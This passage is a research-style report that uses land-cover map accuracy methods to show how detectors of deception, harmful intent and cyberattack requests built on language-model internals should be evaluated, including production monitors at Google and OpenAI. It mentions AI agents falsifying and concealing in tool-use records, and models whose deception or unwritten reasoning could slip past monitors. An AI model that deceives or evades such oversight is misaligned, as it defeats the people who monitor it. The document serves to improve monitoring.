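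A judge can come to share a feature's errors by reading its description. For example, the description of the earlier feature that fires only on lies about money may be "false claims about money". A judge that uses this as its definition won't count other lies as misses, so recall will look high. Like the simulation scores described earlier, this recall shows how well the description fits the feature, not whether the feature detects deception. The judge should use a definition of deception that the team wrote before looking at the feature. It also shouldn't see the feature's activations, because they could influence its answer.

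A judge from the same model family as the network under test may carry a similar risk. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges tend to mark a wrong answer as correct when they would have given the same wrong answer. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the judge, especially those from the same company or family. The study compared models' answers, not their internal features. Still, if a network doesn't represent misleading omissions as deception, a closely related judge may also fail to label them as deception.

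Switching to another company's model may not solve this. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured how strongly judges' errors were correlated when they chose the better of two answers. The correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. A leading model and an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, shared fewer errors than two models from the same group did. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that even two different kinds of judge agreed with each other more than with human labels.

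Such correlations greatly reduce the value of a panel. If three copies of the invented judge made independent errors, a majority vote would cut the false positive rate from 1% to 0.03%, and the perfect detector's apparent recall would rise from 9% to 77%. If their errors had a correlation of 0.4, the same vote would give a false positive rate of about 0.75% and an apparent recall of only 11%, according to a beta-binomial model.

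### Labelling a concept with no agreed definition

So far, each message has had a correct label that the judge could miss. Deception often lacks one. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers don't yet have the examples needed to test a detector of strategic deception, which they define as a systematic attempt to create a false belief in order to achieve something. They describe three problems:

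- A deceptive act may be a reflex. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may simply be responding to the name, without trying to make Alice believe anything.
- A model may be playing a role. Many experiments put it in a fictional scenario that encourages deception, and it is unclear whether following such a prompt counts as an attempt to deceive.
- A prompt may change what the model believes. A statement that contradicts its earlier answers could then be sincere.

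A transcript often contains too little information to answer these questions. Smith and colleagues suggest rerunning the model in slightly different situations to see whether its behaviour depends on what the other party believes. Adding labellers wouldn't help if they all read the same uninformative transcript, just as adding interpreters wouldn't help detect forest clearing from an image taken before it happened.

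Forest has no single natural definition either. The US inventory that supplied the Minnesota plots defines it as land in forest use that covers at least 0.4 hectares, has at least 10% tree cover and is at least about 37 metres wide. Other maps use different thresholds, but each has a stated rule. A team testing a detector could likewise define its concept as "the model's output contradicts its own output elsewhere in the transcript". Labellers can apply this definition fairly consistently. However, the team would then be measuring accuracy at detecting contradictions, and shouldn't report it as accuracy at detecting deception.

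Mappers have several ways to limit and record uncertainty in labels, and Olofsson and colleagues recommend evaluating possible errors in the reference labels as good practice. One way to limit uncertainty is blind labelling, in which interpreters don't see the map's label. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) took the same precaution in studying a classifier that sorts AI incidents by type of risk. Reviewers labelled the incidents without seeing the classifier's labels. The classifier's precision ranged from 93% for one type of risk to 13% for another, and reviewers who had seen its labels might have accepted some of the mistakes.

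Mappers also use several interpreters and settle disagreements by discussion or, where possible, a site visit. Using several readers matters most for silent inputs. If a person wrongly sees deception in 1% of harmless transcripts, a sample of 2,000 silent ones will produce about 20 false "misses" and perhaps one real one. Two more people can reread every apparent miss with little effort, but this won't catch deception that the first reader overlooked in the other transcripts.

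When two classes are plausible, interpreters sometimes record a second label and their confidence. Radoux and colleagues have interpreters label more points in a pixel until its class is clear enough. In their simulations, this saved 50% to 75% of the work because obvious pixels needed few points. A team labelling transcripts could similarly send only the doubtful ones to additional readers. *Dealing with imperfections in validation data*, from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, points out that some disagreements are between equally valid interpretations. A majority vote would hide these disagreements, so the team should keep the individual labels.

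An "unclear" label lets the team show how much its results depend on the definition. Return to the million transcripts, of which a feature flags 2,000. In this version, 200 checked transcripts from the flagged group include 130 that are clearly deceptive and 30 that are unclear. Among 2,000 checked silent transcripts, one is clearly deceptive and four are unclear. After weighting, the estimates are:

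| Treatment of unclear transcripts | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Count as not deceptive | 65% | 72% |
| Count as deceptive | 80% | 39% |
| Leave out | 76% | 72% |

The broader definition raises precision but nearly halves recall, because each unclear silent transcript represents 499 others. Leaving out the unclear cases makes precision and recall look best overall, although a detector is most likely to fail on these cases.

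## Re-tests on the land and traffic where detectors are used

An accuracy figure applies to the population that the test inputs came from. Someone who uses a world map in one country, or a detector on one company's messages, needs to know the accuracy for that country or those messages, which can differ greatly from the published figure even if the original sample and labels were sound. Mappers have measured this gap by retesting finished maps in particular countries, and several teams have tested safety detectors on inputs closer to those a deployed system receives.

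### Eleven cropland maps in eight African countries

Food-security agencies use cropland maps to decide which pixels to watch for signs of a poor harvest. In *How accurate are existing land cover maps for agriculture in Sub-Saharan Africa?*, Kerner, Nakalembe and colleagues (2023) tested 11 public maps in eight countries. Some of the maps cover Africa and others cover the whole world, and their pixels are between 10 metres and a kilometre wide.

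The team drew points uniformly at random in seven countries. Because Mali has so little cropland, the team drew equal numbers of points there from four strata, based on how green the land looks from space. At least two people labelled each point from monthly satellite images without seeing the maps. The table orders the countries by the share of points that were cropland. It gives the average accuracies for cropland across the maps, then those of WorldCover, a world map from the European Space Agency.

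| Country | Points | Cropland share of points | Average user's accuracy | Average producer's accuracy | WorldCover, user's | WorldCover, producer's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mali | 447 | 2% | 15% | 44% | 30% | 81% |
| Zambia | 489 | 4% | 51% | 74% | 61% | 75% |
| Kenya | 573 | 6% | 46% | 77% | 61% | 34% |
| Uganda | 233 | 11% | 38% | 66% | 77% | 43% |
| Malawi | 154 | 20% | 58% | 70% | 71% | 83% |
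| Togo | 182 | 28% | 71% | 54% | 91% | 70% |
| Tanzania | 1,201 | 36% | 88% | 51% | 94% | 60% |
| Rwanda | 107 | 40% | 76% | 72% | 91% | 74% |

The maps also disagree with one another. In each country, at most 0.4% of pixels are cropland on all 11 maps. The maps agree far more often on where there is no cropland, as all 11 do for 70% of pixels in Mali. In Rwanda, they split five to six on 24% of pixels. Most of the disagreement is along the edges of farmland.

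Combining the maps by majority vote gave an average F1 of 0.65, no better than the best single maps. Kerner and colleagues suggest that the maps share some errors, since one of the 11 was built partly from three of the others.

Some of the measured error comes from differences in definition. The labellers looked for fields sown or harvested within a 12-month period, whereas several maps also count fallow land, orchards or tea plantations as cropland. The team discarded every point on which the labellers disagreed. Those points were probably hard for the maps too, so the true accuracies may be lower. The figures for Mali are the least reliable, because the sample there has only ten cropland points and the published formulas weight points by map class rather than by greenness stratum.

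### A precise average that fits few countries

WorldCover's validation report gives a user's accuracy of 71.4% and a producer's accuracy of 50.8% for cropland in Africa, each plus or minus 0.7 points. Although WorldCover's definition of cropland is close to the one the labellers used, its user's accuracy ranges from 30% to 94% across the eight countries, and its producer's accuracy from 34% to 83%. The map shows more than four fifths of the cropland in Malawi but only about a third in Kenya, where an agency relying on the figure for Africa would expect it to show half.

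The margin of 0.7 points measures the sampling uncertainty in the average for Africa, not how much accuracy varies between countries. It would be just as narrow whether every country had the same accuracy or half had 20% and half had 80%. The country figures have standard errors of up to 12 points for user's accuracy, but the range between countries is much larger.

The makers of other maps had published figures that were even further from the local results:

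- A combined map by Nabil and colleagues had a reported user's accuracy of 94% for Africa. Kerner and colleagues measured 90% in Tanzania, 35% in Uganda and 13% in Mali. This map counts fallow land and plantations, which explains part of the drop.
- *Dynamic World* had a reported accuracy of 88.9% for crops. On average it showed only 30% of the cropland in the eight countries.
- Esri's world map had a reported overall accuracy of 85%. In Mali its overall accuracy was even higher, at 97%, but it labelled none of the cropland points as cropland.

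Models trained separately for each region tended to do better than single models trained for the whole world, although WorldCover, one of the best maps in the comparison, comes from a single global model.

### Why recall carries over better than precision

User's accuracy rises with the share of cropland. Across the eight countries, the correlation between that share and the average user's accuracy is about 0.9, with or without Mali. Producer's accuracy does not rise in this way.

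The reason is easiest to see by rewriting the earlier formula for precision as odds, the number of correct alarms for each false one. With *r* for recall, *f* for the false positive rate and *π* for prevalence,

correct alarms / false alarms = (*r* / *f*) × (*π* / (1 − *π*)).

The first factor depends on how well the detector separates the two kinds of input, while the second depends only on how common the concept is. When a team moves a detector to a new population, the first factor may stay the same, but the second always changes.

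WorldCover's user's accuracy for cropland is 61% in Zambia and 94% in Tanzania, because cropland makes up 4% of the points in Zambia and 36% in Tanzania. The published accuracies imply that the map wrongly shows cropland on about 2% of the other land in both countries. The map separates cropland from other land slightly better in Zambia, where the ratio *r*/*f* is about 37, compared with 28 in Tanzania. With Tanzania's share of cropland, the Zambian map would have a user's accuracy of about 95%.

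Developers of detectors often report recall at a fixed false positive rate, such as 1%. Neither number depends on how common the concept is. If the concept is rare, a team needs hardly any labels to set the false positive rate again in a new population. For example, if one message in 1,000 contains the concept, the team can choose the threshold that flags the top 1% of messages. At most a tenth of the flagged messages can contain the concept, so the false positive rate is between about 0.9% and 1%.

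Recall at that threshold is harder to check because it requires examples of the concept from the new population. Reusing the recall from the original test assumes that the concept's examples still score as high relative to everything else. WorldCover's producer's accuracy was 34% in Kenya and 83% in Malawi, so such an assumption can fail badly. Earlier researchers blamed the poor accuracy of African cropland maps on small, scattered fields, mixed land cover and cloud, all of which vary from place to place.

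### Deception in records of agents at work

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained linear probes, which compute weighted sums of a model's activations, to detect strategic deception. Later papers cite their work as evidence that such probes can succeed across varied datasets.

*AgentDecept* (2026) tests probes on more realistic material, the records of AI agents using tools under pressure. The agents were Google's Gemini models, but the probes used the activity of another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the records. The probes could therefore pick up signs of deception in the records, but not anything inside Gemini that left no trace in them.

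The probe for falsification had an AUC of 0.979, which is close to perfect. At a threshold that gave false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the records that a judge had marked as containing falsification. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught 18.9%. A combined detector that also covered concealment and equivocation had an AUC of 0.943 and caught 35.9% at the 2% setting.

Recall is measured per record, while the false positive rate is measured per turn. If one alarm is enough to flag a record and false alarms are independent, a harmless record with 30 turns has a 45% chance of being flagged at the 2% setting and a 26% chance at the 1% setting. To calculate precision from the published figures, anyone reviewing the flagged records would also need the false positive rate per record and the share of real records that contain deception.

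### High-stakes conversations

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, looked for the broader concept of high-stakes conversations, in which a model's output could lead to significant harm, such as those involving medical or investment advice. They trained probes on the activity of Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, using only synthetic conversations written by GPT-4o. They then tested the probes on six outside datasets with about 6,500 examples in total. These include doctors' notes, mental-health conversations and requests meant to provoke harmful answers. Five of the six datasets consist of natural text.

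The outside datasets make this a real test on new material, but the team filtered and rebalanced them. GPT-4o rated each example's stakes from 1 to 10, and the team dropped examples rated 4 to 7 or rated with low confidence. It then balanced each dataset so that half of the examples were high-stakes.

Dropping the middle ratings probably makes the probes look better, as leaving out unclear transcripts did in the earlier example. McKenzie and colleagues report that their probes did worse on datasets where human labellers agreed less.

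The average AUC was above 0.91. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes conversations, and the best language-model classifier caught 55%. If 1% of real conversations were high-stakes and the probe's detection and false positive rates stayed the same, about 30% of its alarms would be correct. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither the probes nor most of the language models could work alone where false alarms directly affect users. They consider probes more promising as a first filter with a much higher false positive rate.

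Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from a test dataset's own source to the training data improved the probes significantly, and with more examples the probes outperformed the best language model that relied on instructions alone. Regional cropland models benefit from local data in a similar way. The result also means that a score from a probe trained only on synthetic text may understate what a team could achieve with some of its own traffic.

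Hand-written examples showed one reason for the gap. The probe classed a question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, and changed its answer when the word "emergency" was removed. A probe can learn such associations from synthetic training data, and how many false positives they cause depends on how often the word appears in harmless messages on a particular service.

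### Harmful intent and a nearly perfect AUC

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published tests of whether autoencoder features could detect harmful intent in users' requests. They used Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model. The training prompts combined harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, with harmless instructions from the Alpaca dataset. A second test set of 3,850 prompts came from other collections and included harmless requests that models often refuse by mistake. The team also added harmless tasks that quote harmful text, such as a request for synonyms of that text's key words.

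A linear probe reached an AUC of 0.999 on the second test set. The best single autoencoder feature did much worse and could not fit even the training data. Probes that combined about 20 features fitted the training data but lost more accuracy than the linear probe on the new prompts. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed about half the gap. Kantamneni and colleagues found the same general pattern across many other concepts, but this test also deliberately used a different population.

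Each prompt's label depends largely on which collection it came from, so a classifier may learn incidental differences between the collections instead of harmfulness. In an early version, one of the features that best separated the two classes responded to question marks, because all the harmful prompts were instructions and only the harmless set contained questions. The team standardised the formatting after finding this and similar differences. A mapper would face the same problem if all the examples of cleared land came from dry-season images and all the examples of intact forest from wet-season ones, because a classifier could score well by recognising the season.

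The results are all AUC values, with no threshold, recall or precision. An AUC does guarantee some recall, but only at false positive rates that are not too low. It is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate. If recall is *r* at a false positive rate of *f*, it can't be higher than *r* at any lower rate, so an area of at least *f*(1 − *r*) lies above the curve. The whole area above the curve is 1 − AUC, and therefore

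*r* ≥ 1 − (1 − AUC) / *f*.

With an AUC of 0.999, recall must be at least 90% at a false positive rate of 1%, but the formula guarantees nothing at a rate of 0.1%. With the high-stakes probes' AUC of 0.91, it guarantees nothing at any rate below 9%. An alarm for a rare concept has to work at low false positive rates, where even an excellent AUC puts almost no limit on what recall could be.

### One threshold on several kinds of Gemini traffic

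*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed results by type of input. Its probes are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks from the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Such requests are hard to distinguish from the ordinary work of people who defend computer systems.

The team built separate test sets for different kinds of harmless and harmful prompts. Security experts chose and labelled the short attacks and the short harmless security questions. The ordinary prompts came from coding traffic with personal information removed, and the team counted them as harmless. The team made the long prompts by surrounding a request with whole code repositories, so the long ordinary prompts average more than 900,000 tokens.

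The team chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates on validation data. The weights were 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for misses and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. The validation prompts for ordinary traffic were not about coding, while all the test prompts were, so the test includes a change of population.

How many false alarms these weights allow for each extra attack caught depends on how common attacks are. The rule gives one percentage point of false alarms on ordinary prompts the same weight as ten points of recall. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, a million prompts include about 1,000 attacks and 999,000 ordinary prompts. One point of false alarms is then about 10,000 ordinary prompts flagged, and ten points of recall are 100 attacks, so catching one more attack offsets about 100 false alarms. If only one prompt in 100,000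 is an attack, it offsets about 10,000.

The table compares three of the probes, each at its own chosen threshold:

| Test inputs | Attention probe | Maximum-score probe | Selected probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **False positive rate** | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 0.3% | 1.9% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary long prompts | 0.0% | 44.0% | 1.2% |
| Harmless short security questions | 10.1% | 17.5% | 6.7% |
| **Recall** | | | |
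| Short attacks | 90% | 92% | 91% |
| Long attacks | 12% | 100% | 97% |
| Attacks spread over several turns | 64% | 97% | 74% |

The three probes have almost the same recall on short attacks but very different recall on long ones. The attention probe takes a weighted average over all the tokens in a prompt, so hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens can outweigh a short harmful request. The maximum-score probe uses only the highest-scoring tokens. It detects every long attack but also flags 44% of long harmless prompts, because a longer prompt has more tokens that could score high by chance. The selected probe averages over a sliding window of ten tokens and takes the highest average, which largely avoids both problems.

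The team trained all three only on short prompts. A test limited to short prompts would have favoured the attention probe, which misses almost nine in ten long attacks.

### When the mix of cases changes

As the earlier example of lies and omissions showed, recall depends on the mix of positive cases. The false positive rate depends on the mix of harmless inputs in the same way. If *aₖ* is the share of attacks that are of kind *k*, and *bₖ* is the share of harmless inputs of kind *k*, then

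recall = Σ *aₖrₖ* and false positive rate = Σ *bₖfₖ*,

where *rₖ* and *fₖ* are the rates for each kind. The overall rates can therefore change even if the detector performs exactly as before on every kind.

Suppose the attention probe is used on two services, a general coding assistant and a service for a company that tests computer security. On both, one prompt in 1,000 is an attack. For simplicity, all the harmless prompts are short, and attacks are either short or long.

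| | General assistant | Security company |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts that are security questions | 1% | 20% |
| Attacks that are in long prompts | 5% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 0.4% | 2.3% |
| Recall | 86% | 51% |
| Precision | 18% | 2% |

Precision falls from 18% to 2% even though prevalence is the same in both columns. On the same two services, the selected probe's recall would stay above 90%, but its precision would fall from 11% to 5% because it flags many harmless security questions.

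Raising the threshold at the security company would bring the false positive rate back down to 0.4% but also lower recall below 51%. Recall at a fixed false positive rate can therefore change when the mix changes, and adjusting the threshold can't prevent this.

A team that knows the rates for each kind of input can recalculate the overall rates for its own traffic. It can estimate the mix of harmless inputs by sorting a random sample of its traffic by length and topic, since nearly all the inputs are harmless. The mix of attacks is much harder to estimate, because the team would first have to find a representative set of attacks, including those its detector misses. The calculation also assumes that the rates within each kind stay the same. "Long prompt" may be too broad a category for that assumption to hold, just as "African cropland" was.

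### What laboratories report about monitors in production

Internal-activity monitors are already in use. Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the probes Google now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini. Their main results are for the test sets above and don't include how common attacks are in live traffic or the precision on that traffic.

Their paper also tests a cascade, in which the probe classifies the clear cases and passes uncertain ones to a language model. Passing on about 8% of the inputs gave a lower weighted error than either the probe or the language model alone, although the error bars were wide. *AI Safety at the Frontier: Paper Highlights of January 2026* compares this system with a similar Anthropic system that targets chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and reads the model's answers as well as the prompts. Both systems detect misuse by users,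 not deception by the model, so their results are only indirect evidence about a deception detector.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that monitors the company's own models in internal traffic. Probes form "Layer 0" of the system. Above them are a model that reviews activity, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation and finally people. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and also audits current internal traffic. Recorded incidents are known to contain the problem, so they can reveal when the system misses kinds of problem that someone has already found. An audit can reveal other kinds of misses if it includes a random sample of traffic that raised no alarm.

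According to *Rogue AI Agents: Is Surface Level Monitoring Enough*, a post on the forum LessWrong, OpenAI's probes check every token that a model produces. Longer tasks then bring more chances for a false alarm, as they did for the maximum-score probe. If each token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of a false positive, a harmless task of 500,000 tokens would have a 39% chance of setting off an alarm. Accuracy measured on short conversations would be a poor guide to accuracy on such tasks.

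In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) of Anthropic explains why such monitors are increasingly needed. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only the written reasoning and the output may miss more. Lindsey concludes that improving, evaluating and deploying techniques that inspect a model's internal activity directly has become more urgent. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) says more broadly that many monitoring techniques are new and "their efficacy and limits are poorly understood".

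When a probe is one layer among several, later layers can dismiss its false alarms, but they can't catch the records it misses if they see only what it passes on. If a probe passes on 80% of deceptive records and the later layers recognise 95% of those, the whole system catches 76%, and improving the later layers could raise that to at most 80%.

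## Which accuracy to report for which use, and what to report with it

How accurate a map needs to be depends on its use. Inspectors who travel to stop illegal clearing need few false alarms, because each one wastes a trip, but they can accept a map that misses some clearings. A mapper who only wants to divide a country into strata needs a map that misses little, but can accept false alarms because the reference sample will correct for them. Both examples come from *Land Cover and Change Map Accuracy Assessment and Area Estimation Good Practices* (Tyukavina, Stehman and colleagues, 2025), the protocol of the Committee on Earth Observation Satellites, through which space agencies coordinate their work.

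### Naming a feature, running an alarm and claiming an absence

Researchers may name what a feature responds to, use it as an alarm, or treat its silence as evidence that a behaviour is absent. Each use needs a different figure. Take an invented feature for weapons requests, on a service that receives a million messages:

| Activation | Messages | Weapons requests | Share that are weapons requests |
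|---|---|---|---|
| Above 8 | 400 | 360 | 90% |
| 4 to 8 | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |
| 2 to 4 | 4,000 | 160 | 4% |
| 0 to 2 | 20,000 | 80 | 0.4% |
| Exactly 0 | 974,600 | 100 | 0.01% |
| **Total** | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |

The next table gives the results for four thresholds and for a feature that never fires:

| Threshold | Messages flagged | Precision | Recall | Silent messages without the concept |
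|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never fires | 0 | undefined | 0% | 99.90% |
| 8 | 400 | 90% | 36% | 99.94% |
| 4 | 1,400 | 47% | 66% | 99.97% |
| 2 | 5,400 | 15% | 82% | 99.98% |
| 0 | 25,400 | 3.5% | 90% | 99.99% |

Naming the feature "weapons requests" is a claim about everything it fires on, so the name needs to be backed by user's accuracy over the whole activation range. The strongest activations support the name, but only 3.5% of all firings are weapons requests. If most of the rest are chemistry homework, "chemistry" is probably a better name. A name doesn't strictly need producer's accuracy, since a feature that fires only on French text responds to French even if it misses half of the French text. But calling it "the French feature" suggests that it catches most French, and only producer's accuracy can support that.

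An alarm needs user's accuracy to show the reviewers' workload and producer's accuracy to show the share of real requests the alarm misses. Reviewers read about two messages for each real weapons request at a threshold of 4, and 28 at a threshold of 0.

An alarm may also need a measure of delay. For alerts about illegal logging, Tyukavina and colleagues recommend reporting the typical lag between clearing and alert alongside the usual accuracies, because speed can matter more than getting every pixel right. Delay matters in the same way for an alarm about an AI agent that deletes files, because the error matrix counts the alarm as a hit even if it sounds too late to save them.

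A claim of absence needs producer's accuracy. At 0.1% prevalence, a feature that never fires is right 99.9% of the time it is silent, because 99.9% of messages don't contain the concept. The last column of the table therefore barely changes while recall rises from 0% to 90%. A better measure of what silence on one message shows is how far it lowers the odds that the concept is present. With *r* for recall and *f* for the false positive rate, silence multiplies those odds by

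(1 − *r*) / (1 − *f*).

For the feature that never fires, this factor is 1, so the lack of firing is no evidence about whether the concept is present. At a threshold of 0, the factor is about 0.1, so when the feature doesn't fire, the concept is roughly ten times less likely to be present.

People usually want to make the claim about a whole log. A feature's misses on different transcripts are seldom independent. If they were, a feature with recall *r* would miss all *m* transcripts that contain the behaviour with probability (1 − *r*)ᵐ. With a recall of 75%, that is 25% for one transcript and 1.6% for three, so a log with no detections would be strong evidence that the behaviour is very rare or absent. But a feature could have a recall of 75% because it always detects three equally common kinds of deception and never detects a fourth. It would then miss every deceptive transcript from a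 model that deceives only in the fourth way.

A team that wants to claim that a behaviour is absent from a log needs to know the feature's recall for each kind of that behaviour. The team can't measure recall on a log that contains no examples, so it has to use other inputs known to contain the behaviour and argue that the feature would respond the same way to the model's own cases.

### Setting a threshold from the cost of each error

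The usual accuracy measures weigh all errors equally, but Tyukavina and colleagues note that some errors can do more damage than others. A team that can put a cost on each kind can choose its threshold directly. Suppose that a false alarm costs $4 of a reviewer's time and a missed weapons request costs $200 in expected harm:

| Threshold | False alarms | Misses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 40 | 640 | $128,160 |
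| 4 | 740 | 340 | $70,960 |
| 2 | 4,580 | 180 | $54,320 |
| 0 | 24,500 | 100 | $118,000 |

A threshold of 2 costs the least, even though 85% of its alarms are false. A threshold of 4 has the highest F1 score but costs about $17,000 more.

The general rule concerns the inputs just above the threshold. Flagging a band of activations pays if the share *p* of its messages that contain the concept satisfies

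*p* > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

Here the right-hand side is 4/204, or about 2%. The band from 2 to 4 has a precision of 4%, so it passes, while the band from 0 to 2 has a precision of 0.4%, so it fails. At a threshold of 0, the detector's overall precision is 3.5%, which exceeds 2% only because the strong activations raise the average. Relying on that overall figure would wrongly justify reviewing the weakest band, which would cost about $80,000 in false alarms and prevent $16,000 of harm.

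Nobody can say exactly how much worse a missed weapons request is than a false alarm, but the team can choose a threshold without an exact figure. Of the thresholds in the table, 2 is the best as long as a miss is between 24 and 249 times as bad as a false alarm. A report can state that range so that readers who disagree about the ratio can see whether their disagreement would change the choice of threshold.

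The 100 weapons requests with zero activation don't affect the choice of threshold, because the feature misses them at every threshold. The team can therefore choose one by labelling only inputs on which the feature fires. If the team checks 200 random messages from the weakest band and finds no weapons requests, their share of that band is below 1.5% with 95% confidence, by the rule of three. That is low enough to leave the band out. To state recall, the team still has to do the laborious search through messages with zero activation.

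### Fixing the population and the unit

Before scoring anything, the team should define the population precisely enough to draw a random sample from it, for example "Messages to the coding assistant in October, in all languages, excluding accounts that opted out of storage" rather than "User messages". Stehman and Foody add that the error matrix should reflect the true shares of the classes. If 3–5% of a region has changed but the matrix shows change on half of it, the assessment does not describe that region. By this criterion, a balanced test set doesn't describe a stream in which the concept is rare.

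A team scoring a detector also has to choose its units. Mappers distinguish the unit they sample, the unit they judge and the surrounding area they consider when judging it. For example, a mapper may sample blocks of 100 pixels and judge each pixel separately. If the definition of forest requires at least half a hectare of trees, the interpreter also has to look at neighbouring pixels, because a pixel 30 metres wide covers only 0.09 hectares. Similarly, a team could sample whole transcripts, judge each message and let the labeller read the earlier conversation.

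Tyukavina and colleagues warn that mappers often judge whole blocks and mistakenly report the result as the accuracy of a pixel map. The same mistake can badly distort a detector's precision. Suppose a feature fires in ten transcripts. Nine contain deception, and the feature fires on 10 tokens in each. The tenth is long and harmless, and the feature fires on 910 of its tokens. Precision is then 90% per transcript but 9% per token. Reviewers who open one transcript per alarm need the per-transcript figure, while a system that cuts off the model's answer at a flagged token needs a figure per token or per interruption.

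Some units also last longer than others. A fixed grid of pixels stays the same when mappers revise a map, but polygons drawn around the map's classes may change. Similarly, when a company replaces its model, a user's message stays the same, but a transcript changes because it includes the model's answers. The tokens may also change if the new model divides text differently.

### Separate inputs for choosing a feature and scoring it

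Choosing features on one sample and scoring them on another, as advised earlier, matters most when there are many candidates. Suppose that each of a million features fires on a random tenth of messages and that none has anything to do with weapons. A team tests them on 20 weapons requests and 20 other messages. On average, about 50 features will fire on at least eight of the weapons requests and on none of the other messages. Each will appear to have a precision of 100% and a recall of at least 40%. On new messages, each would have a recall of about 10%, and the messages it flagged would be no more likely than any others to be weapons requests.

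The team should also use the selection sample to set the threshold. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) used 7,063 prompts for selection and kept a further 1,755 for evaluation. The report should state how many candidates the team considered, because the best candidate needs more scrutiny if it was chosen from a million than if it was chosen from ten.

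Statistical tests can limit the number of chance matches when selecting features. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, compared 512 features with "knockoffs", artificial copies that imitate the features' statistical patterns but have no link to the label. To be selected, a feature has to predict the label clearly better than its copy. The procedure selected 129 features for detecting sentiment, with a target of at most 10% false discoveries on average. Whether it meets that target depends on how well the copies imitate the features. Enkhbayar generated the copies from a bell-shaped approximation, but sparse features are zero on most inputs. A feature with a real link to the label may also still be too inaccurate to use.

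Related inputs should stay together when data is split into training and test sets. *ESSI* (2026), a search method for autoencoder features in image models, splits its data by image, so patches of one photograph never appear in both sets. Sialelli and colleagues describe how this separation fails in mapping when neighbouring satellite tiles overlap and the same ground appears in both sets. Text might be split by conversation, user, or prompt template.

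Mappers don't remove everything from the test set that resembles the training data. If they excluded the land around every training site, the accuracy would apply only to the remaining land. Similarly, a team that deletes every test message resembling a training message measures accuracy only on unusual messages. A random sample drawn independently of the training data avoids both problems.

Grouping also affects the margin of error. If each group contributes *m* inputs and the correlation within groups is *ρ*, the variance of an average grows by a factor of about 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With 50 conversations of 20 messages each and a correlation of 0.5, 1,000 labels give about as much information as 95 independent ones.

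### What the mapping protocol asks authors to report

Tyukavina and colleagues regard a map without an accuracy assessment as an untested hypothesis. They advise map-makers to plan the assessment before production starts and to spend at least 30% of the total budget on it. Their reporting rules cover the three parts of an assessment:

- **Sampling design.** Authors state the population, the unit, how they drew the sample, the size of each stratum and the number of labels in it, any clusters, and the reasons for the sample size. They also disclose every departure from the plan.
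- **Response design.** Authors describe the evidence and its dates, the labelling rules, the labellers' training, whether the labellers could see the map's answer, and how the authors checked quality. They publish the label for each unit where possible.
- **Analysis.** Authors give the error matrix as shares of the total area, overall accuracy, user's and producer's accuracy for every class, standard errors, and the formulas. The protocol also recommends an estimate of each class's true area.

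It grades independence as well. The lowest grade goes to map-makers who test on labels set aside from their own training data. The middle grade requires a separate sample and labellers who don't know the map's class, and the highest also requires that a different organisation run the test. A company that scores its own detector could reach the middle grade with a separate sample and blind labellers, but would need an outside evaluator for the highest.

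Most of these rules also apply to features. The next table lists what a feature report should contain. The right-hand column is a rough judgement of current practice, based on studies from Bricken and colleagues (2023) to Kramár and colleagues (2026), though individual studies differ.

| Item | Practice in feature studies |
|---|---|
| Model and version, feature or probe | Usually given |
| Threshold, and the rule for combining tokens | Often omitted, since AUC and correlation need no threshold |
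| Intended use, and the population of inputs in that use | Usually omitted; authors name a test set instead |
| Unit drawn, unit judged and context shown to labellers | Sometimes given |
| How the authors drew the inputs | Usually given |
| Size of each stratum and the resulting weights | Usually omitted |
| Inputs removed, and why | Usually given |
| Number of candidate features, and the sample used to choose | Sometimes given |
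| Definition of the concept, and who or what applied it | Usually given, though often only as a feature's own description |
| Labellers' or judge's error rates, and whether they worked blind | Sometimes given |
| Error matrix as shares of the population | Usually omitted |
| Precision and recall, each with a confidence interval | Usually omitted as a pair |
| Estimated prevalence, with a confidence interval | Usually omitted |
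| Accuracy by activation level and by kind of input | Sometimes given |
| Labels and activations for each input | Sometimes available, mainly for public test sets |
| Date of the test and plan for repeating it | Usually omitted |

Many of the omissions are reasonable for a study that only compares training methods, but they matter when someone cites the study as evidence that a detector will work in a product. Several are easy to correct because the strata and thresholds are already known. Estimating precision and recall for a real population is harder because it requires access to traffic and many more labels.

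Under the protocol, mappers who can't reveal where their field plots are should share their data without the locations. Similarly, a company that can't publish the text of its sampled messages for privacy reasons could still publish each message's label, stratum, weight and activation. Anyone could then recalculate both accuracies at any threshold, although nobody outside the company could check the labels. Withholding the text also prevents other developers from training on it.

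### Testing again after a model update

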